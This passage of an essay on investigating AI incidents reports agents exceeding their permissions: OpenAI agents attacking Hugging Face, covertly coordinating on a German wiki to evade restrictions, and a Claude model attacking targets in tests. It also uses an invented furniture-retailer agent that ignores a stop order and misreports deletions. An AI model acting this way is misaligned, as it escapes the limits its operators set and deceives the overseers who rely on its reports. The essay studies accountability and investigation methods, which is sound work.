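Anthropic's judgments deserve less trust than these details. It wrote that the cases "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact, but it has an interest in that conclusion and was assessing only the cases it had found. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in September, described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, which 20 incomplete forms don't establish. Anthropic's word, "unintended", is fairer but doesn't describe the company's decision to give the model access to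 live websites. A report can avoid both "fraudulent" and "unintended" by stating how many forms the model sent, and where.

Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved. It said they had asked it not to, and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but they meant readers couldn't check Anthropic's account with the organisations. The Philadelphia police and the State Department have since given their own accounts, so at least two of the cases no longer depend on Anthropic's account alone.

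A developer can also publish records along with its account. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies during security tests. When Anthropic assessed its security incidents in September, it released a transcript it had used in an experiment. Its researchers had edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Other researchers can now try their own variations, but they can't tell from one transcript whether the rest are similar, because Anthropic chose which one to release.

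### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI initially agreed on two days on site, at the end of July. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. METR says the extra visits greatly strengthened its report.

The two organisations agreed on seven questions. METR would establish which models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. At OpenAI's request, it would also ask whether the test's design had contributed.

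None of the questions was about OpenAI's staff. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repairs, so METR, however independent, had no mandate to ask why people had let the test continue after the June alert. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. OpenAI told METR that it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, but checking this was also out of scope.

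METR kept control of its conclusions, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also made changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that, apart from redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

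METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Although that is a large gift for a non-profit, METR used it to read OpenAI's transcripts, so it's a weak motive for going easy on the company.

METR wants developers to invite it back, which can influence how it reports on them. In a footnote, it wrote that it relies on good working relationships with companies and was "consciously aware" that its work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that this awareness had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR nevertheless stands by its substantive conclusions and thinks the access it received set an excellent precedent.

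*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought OpenAI's terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is fair about the time limit but less fair about the missing evidence, because METR received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. However, METR couldn't run the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

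David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that access is at OpenAI's discretion and that groups like METR want to stay "in the company's good graces". METR largely concedes this objection in a footnote. Krueger would prefer dozens of investigators who have as much time and access as they need and come from organisations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company.

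METR's findings are the best evidence that it didn't give in to its host. It reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that hardly any considered alerting a human. A group that had given in would probably have been vaguer. But readers still can't see which sentences METR softened, and however frankly it wrote, it couldn't have answered a question that the agreement left out.

METR published proposals for a more thorough kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it settled terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposals would let outsiders run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Investigators might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR acknowledged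 that this could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, it got the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but it did not get the main model or the training data.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Since then, METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

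A developer's power to veto reviews it dislikes affects readers even if the developer never uses it, because the published reviews could be a selection, like a log excerpt the developer has picked. To tell, readers would need to know how many reviews METR had written.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help its competitors.

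METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they are taking much of the assessment on METR's word. Because METR has seen the records, its word is better than nothing, but it is not as good as seeing them. Neither document investigates an incident, so Anthropic's new terms remain untested in a case where its own staff may have made the mistake.

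### The German wiki

Nightingale's researchers could investigate without an invitation because the agents had left their messages in public. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who heads Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity and found it on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. Stan (2026) notes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off.

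*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki. The agents had been working on timed tasks that involved looking up facts online. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

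Much of the evidence comes from the wiki's edit history, which keeps old versions of pages and the time of each change. Many agents used account names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. SiliconANGLE also reports that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use heavily. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident, which settles whose agents they were.

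Whether people at OpenAI knew in June is a separate question. The wiki also publicly records its visitors' internet addresses, and the researchers identified some as related to OpenAI. The first such visit came on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, visits came from 33 OpenAI-related addresses.

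collusion.wiki concludes that OpenAI discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down. The first part is well supported. A wiki this obscure had few ordinary readers, and 33 addresses from one company in a single day look like colleagues passing round a link. An address identifies a connection, not a person, so the number of people could be smaller or larger. Some of the visits could also have come from automated programs, although the researchers tried to separate staff from agents.

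The second part is less certain. The visit and the stop would seldom have fallen within a day of each other by chance, but they may have had a common cause. The tasks could have ended on schedule, and staff could have found the wiki while reviewing the results. In that case OpenAI would still have known about the wiki but not intervened. Its task records from 22 June would show which explanation is right.

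The fact that somebody at OpenAI had seen the wiki also doesn't show who decided to keep quiet. Stan reports that Reuters found OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before September and had not disclosed it while they were dealing with the Hugging Face breach. The visitor log points to late June, more than two months before September. Both can be true if technical staff found the wiki in June and more senior people heard of it later. Under the Texas court's rule about Adams's prosecutors, the company's conduct would be judged from the earlier date.

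According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. As she reports it, the denial doesn't cover executives who aren't lawyers. In a statement on X, OpenAI called the affair an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed. It added that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and that OpenAI was developing one. It didn't say what it had known or when.

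OpenAI had already told the public about a message board by then. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so a reader could reasonably have blamed the test. The agents on the wiki, by contrast, were looking up facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, rightly emphasises this difference because it shows that such behaviour can arise from a harmless task.

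Mowshowitz calls the affair a cover-up and points out that OpenAI's technical report omitted it. The dates also mattered for METR, whose period began four days after the agents largely stopped using the wiki. OpenAI's stated reason for that date may still be true. Several of its staff also disclosed the general problem, telling METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. METR reported this in a footnote that didn't mention the wiki.

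Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki first. That is hard to know. OpenAI's staff recognised another message board on 27 June and still advised that the test could go on, so more information might not have changed their minds, though public criticism might have.

Nightingale's evidence also has limits. Its researchers could read what the agents posted but not their chains of thought, and they couldn't recover some deleted pages because the wiki doesn't save very short edits. Nightingale looks for rogue agents, so it benefits from finding dramatic ones. But it published its data, with personal details removed, so a sceptic can count the edits without asking permission. Nobody outside OpenAI can check METR's transcripts in this way.

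Other outsiders have since found similar traces. Fortune (2026) reported that Nightingale had identified more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this itself. Outsiders can make such discoveries only when agents leave traces on someone else's machines, so Nightingale would have found nothing if an agent had done all its damage inside OpenAI.

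### The NTSB and its parties

A public body with legal powers can investigate what Nightingale couldn't. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and some serious accidents on roads, railways and water. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly so it could criticise the department's regulators. The board decides what to investigate, can subpoena documents and witnesses, takes custody of flight recorders and writes its own report.

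The US National Transportation Safety Board can't fine or prosecute anyone. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it somewhat easier for companies to be frank, although their employees know that the same facts may reach court in other ways.

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and can't keep an expert on every aircraft engine, so it appoints manufacturers, airlines and unions as parties to an investigation. Their technical staff help examine the wreckage and the data under an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. The parties don't take part in the final analysis, but each can submit proposed findings. The NTSB puts these in a public file, so readers can compare a manufacturer's version with the official one.

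RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the party system in *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB had commissioned. The companies best able to help after a crash are often the ones that victims' families will sue. RAND argued that this conflict of interest could compromise an investigation, and that the NTSB should rely more on independent experts from universities and government laboratories. Investigators of AI incidents would find such experts harder to recruit, because few people outside a developer know how it trained a particular model, and many of those with comparable skills work for its competitors.

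The NTSB can discipline a party that publishes its own account first. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla announced that the car had warned him earlier in the drive to put his hands on the wheel. The NTSB's preliminary report later showed that those warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. Tesla's statement was true, but it encouraged people to picture a driver ignoring an alarm. The NTSB said it had removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information prematurely, while Tesla said it had withdrawn.

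Even an investigator with legal powers can't obtain records that nobody kept. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 over Oregon in January 2024, the NTSB tried to find out who had removed and refitted it at the factory. Boeing couldn't find any record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the relevant video. An AI investigator would face the same problem if a developer deleted its logs after 30 days, so it would need the power to issue an order preserving them as soon as it heard of an incident.

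With powers like the NTSB's, METR could have chosen which period to examine, collected the transcripts itself and demanded the staff messages from June. OpenAI's engineers could still have explained how the package service worked, but as a party to the investigation, with no right to redact the report.

Individual members of Congress have much less power than that because they can't issue subpoenas on their own. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer their questions. Mowshowitz dates OpenAI's reply to 31 August, four days before Nightingale published, and says it failed to mention the wiki even though one question clearly asked about such incidents. A committee could subpoena the logs as well as the answers.

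### Duties to report an incident

The US federal government has alternated between promises and threats. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Ten days later, after Anthropic's disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government of incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the force named no penalties or means of enforcement.

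The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for handling incidents. By mid-November the task force had softened its approach, advising federal agencies to limit, for the next 12 months, the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. This might produce more reports, but it would also remove a reason to be careful if it protected companies that reported late or left things out. The protection should therefore depend on a complete report and preserved logs.

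State laws set firmer requirements but cover a narrow set of incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline.

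Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the wiki affair. Nobody died, and a developer could plausibly argue that sharing answers to a quiz is far from a catastrophe. The developer also decides first whether its incident meets the laws' definition, since the state can't question a decision about an event it doesn't know about.

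Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines Nolan gives (15 days, or two for the most severe cases) come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and access to a model, and fine a company that refuses.

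The public doesn't necessarily learn what developers are required to report. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The date would show whether OpenAI told the regulator before or after Nightingale's researchers found the edits. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist who asked for one would probably not get it.

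## How to assemble a report from conflicting accounts

Since regulators may keep developers' reports confidential, people who want to look up an AI incident often depend on public databases. Two of these databases recorded what OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki, but only one has the right year.

### Two records of the wiki affair

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* (2026) names the source of most of its claims. Its summary begins with what researchers "reported" about agents "apparently linked to OpenAI", and dates the incident to 24 May 2026. It adds that OpenAI objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication. The entry links to the full investigation, two news articles and an OpenAI blog post, which the database lists as the company's response.

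The entry has weaknesses too. It lists DseWiki, a website, both as a victim and as one of the AI systems allegedly involved. The main dispute in the summary is about a word, and the summary omits the much more important question of whether OpenAI's staff had known about the wiki since June.

The OECD's monitor had two AI-generated entries on the incident, and both dated it wrongly. On 5 September 2026, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* gave May 2023 as the start. A day later, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* placed the incident in spring 2024. The OECD may have corrected the entries since. A Reuters headline had placed the events "this spring", so the software that wrote the entries may have had to guess the year.

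Neither summary included OpenAI's objection, and the one dated 2024 stated as fact that OpenAI "was aware for weeks". Anyone counting these entries by year would have found one incident in 2023, another in 2024 and none in 2026.

Somebody needed to check the dates against the wiki's public edit history. More careful attribution would not have fixed them, because "reportedly in May 2023" is just as wrong as "in May 2023".

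### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below takes its steps from the two films and from several kinds of investigation. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Preserve the records. Accident investigators start with this because some recorders overwrite themselves.
2. Take each party's account before that party sees the logs. Some American police forces require this of officers who wore a camera.
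3. Attribute every claim. In *Rashomon*, each version of the samurai's death belongs to a particular teller.
4. List each discrepancy, with the evidence for each version. Intelligence analysts use a similar table to compare explanations.
5. Test the versions against physical traces, or by replay. Morris checked David Harris's story against the drive-in's schedule.
6. Write the findings separately from the accounts, with a level of confidence and a note of what would change them. The NTSB keeps the parties' proposed findings apart from its own report.
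7. Publish the report's scope, redactions, any dissent and earlier versions. METR disclosed its scope and redactions after its visits to OpenAI.

### What to preserve

An agent's transcript is rarely enough to test an account later. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the furniture agent, this would include a copy of the customer list from just before the first deletion. Developers could keep everything for a short default period and extend that period if someone needs to investigate. The default could be longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases.

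Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as those showing who approved a change, which safeguards existed and how staff were supposed to pass on a warning. These records could help explain why OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June alert, a reason that no agent's transcript would show. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend recording who opens the logs, so that an investigator can check whether a party read them before giving its account.

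The retailer should write to the developer on the evening of the deletions and ask it to suspend any routine deletion of logs. The retailer should also save its own evidence, including the manager's phone, the previous night's backup and the agent's replies. If the developer is going to write the report, someone else should receive a copy of the log, or at least its hash, before anyone interprets it.

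### Accounts before logs

Police forces have a similar problem when an officer wearing a camera uses force, because they must decide whether the officer should watch the video before making a statement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* sets out the arguments. Supporters point out that stress distorts memory, and that an honest mistake can make an officer look like a liar. Opponents reply that the video can change what the officer remembers, and that a dishonest officer can fit the story to the footage.

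Police agencies differ on whether officers should watch video of an incident before giving a statement. The Police Executive Research Forum, a policy organisation, recommended watching first in 2014, but now recommends an interview first, then the video and a second statement. In its surveys, the share of agencies that let officers watch first after a serious incident fell from about 92% to 56% in ten years, though the surveys did not cover exactly the same agencies. In May 2024 the Major Cities Chiefs Association recommended letting officers watch first.

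The department's review covers experiments by teams led by Dawes, Blaskovits, Boivin, Vredeveldt and Pezdek, and one reported in *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020).

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes and colleagues | 11 officers | Each officer's report before and after the video | Fewer errors after the video |
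| Blaskovits and colleagues | 51 officers | Reports written with and without the video | More detail with the video, but no significant difference in accuracy |
| Adams and colleagues | 97 students | Statements with and without the video, and with and without a first statement | Greater accuracy with the video, but fewer true details from outside its view |
| Boivin and Gendron | 362 police recruits | Reports with no camera, with a camera, and with a camera and the video | Fewest factual errors after the video |
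| Vredeveldt and colleagues | 102 Dutch officers | Reports written before and after the video | No significant difference, but the early reports improved once officers had watched and revised them |
| Pezdek and colleagues | 61 officers | Answers given twice, with or without the video in between | Greater accuracy with the video, but more changes in what officers recalled |

The video generally helps, but two accounts of the experiment with 11 officers conflict. The department reports that the officers corrected all their errors, while Adams and colleagues write that some errors remained. Only the original paper could show which account is correct.

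Adams and colleagues show why the first statement still matters. Their participants wore a virtual-reality headset and a simulated chest camera while watching a theft in a bar. A week later, half of them wrote a first statement. Half of those who had written one, and half of those who hadn't, then watched their own camera's video, while the rest watched a nature film. Everyone then wrote a final statement or revised their first one. Those who had seen their video were about 98% accurate, compared with about 90% for the others, and they recalled many more correct details.

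But they also dropped things they had really seen. Among participants who had written a first statement, those who then watched their video deleted an average of 2.3 correct details, while those who didn't watch it deleted almost none. The deleted details tended to be ones the camera had missed. The University of Sydney (2020) describes a participant who had reported a drug deal and removed every mention of it after watching the video.

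Writing first therefore did not protect the final statement, so an investigator has to keep the first version as well. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, who worked on the Dutch experiment, recommend that officers keep it and note which moment in the video prompted each later change. A developer's engineer could do the same by citing the log entry that prompted each change.

Printing both versions of an engineer's statement may make readers trust the engineer less. In two experiments with 1,580 people, Anderson et al. (2025) found that a mismatch between an officer's report and the video lowered trust in the officer. An incident report that prints both versions should therefore explain that honest people often misremember details. Otherwise, the engineer has a good reason to refuse to make the first statement.

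The participants in the police studies were in simulations and had little reason to hide anything, so the results are better evidence about memory than about dishonesty. A company may have read its logs for weeks before it gives an account, and it can write that account to fit them. The main reason to hear from the company first is therefore that it may have a motive to mislead, which these experiments did not test.

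The order also matters less when the question is whether a message reached a server, because the manager's memory won't show that however early an investigator asks. It matters more when the question is what someone knew or believed. American courts judge an officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have perceived, so the officer's first impressions are evidence. Similarly, an investigator would want to know what OpenAI's on-call staff understood from the alert in June, before they read an August report that explained it.

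Developers can't always collect accounts before anyone reads the log, because engineers may need it to stop the harm. The engineers can still spend ten minutes writing down what they know first, or colleagues who aren't repairing the system can give their accounts separately. If nobody did this, the report should date each statement and list the records its author had already seen. Investigators should ask the agent an open question that doesn't mention the stop order, such as "What happened last night?"

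Investigators can be influenced too. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) had people read an officer's report and watch the video. The more people identified with the police, the more they recalled details that matched the report. According to Discover, a falsified police report misled volunteers even when the video didn't support it. So whoever reads the furniture agent's log should know which hour to examine, but should list the messages and deletions in the log before reading either side's story.

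### A discrepancy table

After collecting the accounts, the writer can list where they differ. The table below does this for the furniture retailer's case and adds some more invented evidence.

| Question | Versions | Evidence | Finding | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the manager send a stop order? | Manager: yes, at about 21:40. Developer: doesn't know. | The phone lists the message as sent at 21:41. | Yes, with high confidence | Signs that someone had altered the phone's record |
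| Was the agent still deleting records at that time? | Manager: yes. Developer: it may have finished. | The database recorded its last deletion at 21:44. | Yes, with moderate confidence | A difference of three minutes between the clocks |
| Did the order reach the agent? | Manager and agent: yes. Developer: no. | The log contains no order, but it recorded only 60 of 100 test orders. The manager's question to the agent had mentioned the order. | Open | A delivery record from the messaging service, or a replay |
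| Did the agent delete only duplicates? | Agent: yes. Manager: no. | 1,300 of the missing customers appear only once in the previous night's backup. | No, with high confidence | A fault in the backup |

The table splits the dispute into four questions, and the evidence settles three of them. The manager and the developer can both accept that the manager sent the order, even though they disagree about what happened to it next. The table also shows the next step, which is to compare the phone's clock with the database's. This would take a minute, so the writer should do it before publishing.

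A table that lists accounts side by side can make a baseless claim look as credible as a well-supported one, as journalists do when they give both equal space. The evidence and finding columns are there to prevent this false balance. For example, the table includes the agent's statement that it deleted only duplicates, along with the backup that refutes it. Leaving the statement out would be worse, because readers who came across it elsewhere wouldn't know that anyone had checked it.

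An interested party could also try to fill the table with speculation. The developer might suggest that the manager's phone had a virus, or that a competitor sent the deletion commands. The writer should include such a version only if someone is willing to put their name to it and explain what trace it would have left, so that the writer can look for it.

### Why counting the evidence is not enough

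Intelligence agencies have taught a more formal version of this table for decades. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the "analysis of competing hypotheses" to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that confirms what they already think. The analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

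Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom first had a half-day of training in it. All 50 had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

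Nine of the 25 trained analysts correctly chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others whose choice the researchers could count. Random guessing among the four tribes would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

The method made the analysts more thorough. All but two of the trained analysts identified every relevant piece of evidence, compared with 17 of the 25 untrained ones. The trained analysts were also much more likely to consider how well each piece distinguished between the tribes. But only three of them took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. The method has no step for considering size, so it may have drawn their attention away from it.

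The test was small, and most of the trained analysts did not follow the method's rule of judging each hypothesis only by the evidence against it. More practice might have helped. But *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, which tested the method with evidence of uncertain quality, also found no support for the claim that it improves probability judgments.

This suggests that the writer of an incident report should use a table to check that nothing is missing, but not count its entries to reach a verdict. Three news articles that repeat the manager's claim would fill three rows without adding new evidence. The writer should weigh each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, as in the earlier calculation about the stop order, and state the starting odds, which the trained analysts tended to forget.

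### Testing an account by replay

In a replay, investigators run the agent again from its recorded inputs and see whether it behaves as an account says it did.

They need the system information that Ezell and colleagues list, such as the model's exact version and settings. The furniture agent would also need a copy of the customer list as it was that evening, so it could delete records without harming anyone.

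Even with all of this, the agent may not do the same thing twice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually chooses among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Investigators can also reuse the recorded seed, the number from which the software generated its random choices. But identical inputs can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, because the hardware processes many users' requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. One different word early on may lead the agent to run different commands.

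How much an agent's behavior varies between replays depends on the model, the settings and the task, so investigators have to measure it in each case. They can run a hundred replays to get a rough idea of how often the agent behaves in a certain way, since one replay shows only that it can.

Suppose an engineer runs the furniture agent 100 times, inserting a stop order partway through the deletions each time, and the agent stops in 90 of the runs. In another 100 runs without a stop order, it always carries on. Carrying on was therefore ten times as likely in the runs without an order as in the runs with one. Both sides agree that the real agent carried on, so if the rest of the evidence left their accounts equally likely, there would now be a 91% chance that no order reached it. With only 100 runs of each kind, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 20.

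If the agent stopped in only 20 of the 100 runs, the ratio would be 1.25 and the probability 56%. The developer would then have a different problem, which is that its agent usually ignores stop orders.

Investigators can also look for a cause by changing one detail at a time, as Anthropic's researchers did with their edited transcript. An engineer could give the furniture agent a more precise request than "remove duplicate entries" and check whether it still deletes customers who appear only once.

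A replay is an imperfect copy of the event, since the agent might notice signs that the customer list is a test copy and behave more carefully. The developer also has an interest in the result and could repeat the experiment until it liked the answer, so it should announce the number of runs beforehand and publish all of them. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access to the system, at the developer's offices or through a special connection.

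If the developer has withdrawn the model, outsiders can't run the replay, as METR found with OpenAI's research model. The developer may still have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and could restore the model for an investigation.

A replay of the incident should use the model that was running at the time, because a newer one may behave differently. If the developer had since trained its agents to obey stop orders, the newer model would stop every time, and the old agent would look more obedient than it was. A request to preserve the records should therefore cover the model and its surrounding software. If a replay is impossible because the model has been withdrawn, the report should include who withdrew it, when and why.

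### Findings and overlooked causes

The findings belong in a separate part of the report, so readers don't mistake them for testimony. In the retailer's case, a finding might read: "The manager sent a stop order at about 21:41. We could not establish whether it reached the agent." A writer could also say what would change each finding and label it as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues do with dates and figures.

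Causes are harder to establish than times. Accident researchers say that "what you look for is what you find". Every investigation manual assumes some model of how accidents happen, and investigators who follow the manual tend to report the kinds of cause that its model includes. In mock industrial investigations, knowing a worker's or a machine's safety record also biased professional investigators' conclusions, although some teaching about tunnel vision reduced the effect.

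Frameworks for AI incidents have the same weakness. Ezell and colleagues mention an aviation scheme with levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but their own three groups of causes don't include either as a separate category. An investigator who used only their list at OpenAI would have examined the agents' training and reasoning and the design of the test, but nothing on the list would have led them to ask why people let the test continue after the June alert.

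The template by Sidhu and colleagues is better here because it includes organisational context and gaps in governance among the possible causes. But listing these causes doesn't help much if the developer fills in the template. The writers should state in the report which kinds of cause they looked for, and they should ask at least one question about the conduct of every party, including the one reconstructing the incident.

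### What to publish

A report should state the period it covers, the questions investigated and who chose them, so that readers know what it did not cover. Where the writers have removed something, they should mark the place and say what kind of information is missing. If one investigator thinks the stop order probably did arrive, the report should include that view and the reasons for it. Otherwise the group may settle on wording so vague that everyone can sign it.

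Earlier versions should also stay available. Sidhu and colleagues propose giving each incident a number that links its initial, follow-up and final reports. The AI Incident Database already lets readers view an entry's history. If the OECD were to replace "2023" with "2026" without a note, a researcher who had copied the old date could not tell which date was the correction.

### Minor incidents

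The full procedure could take days or weeks, and most incidents don't justify that. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that wider reporting may overburden the people who write reports and the authorities who receive them, but they also cite the argument that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total. They propose first asking only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, and leaving detailed analysis for later if needed.

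For a minor incident, someone should save the records, write down each account with a name and a date, and list what remains in dispute. This might take an hour. Saving the records comes first because deleted logs may be unrecoverable, while replays and interviews can usually be done later.

The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what counts as minor. OpenAI's response to the June alert shows how badly that judgment can go wrong. Anyone harmed by an incident should be able to ask for a fuller investigation, and so should an employee who thinks colleagues have missed something.

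If the furniture retailer restored its customer list from the backup that night, a one-page report would probably be enough. It could leave open whether the stop order reached the agent. If another of the developer's customers later complained that an agent had ignored a stop order, an investigator could reopen the case, provided the developer had kept the log and the model.
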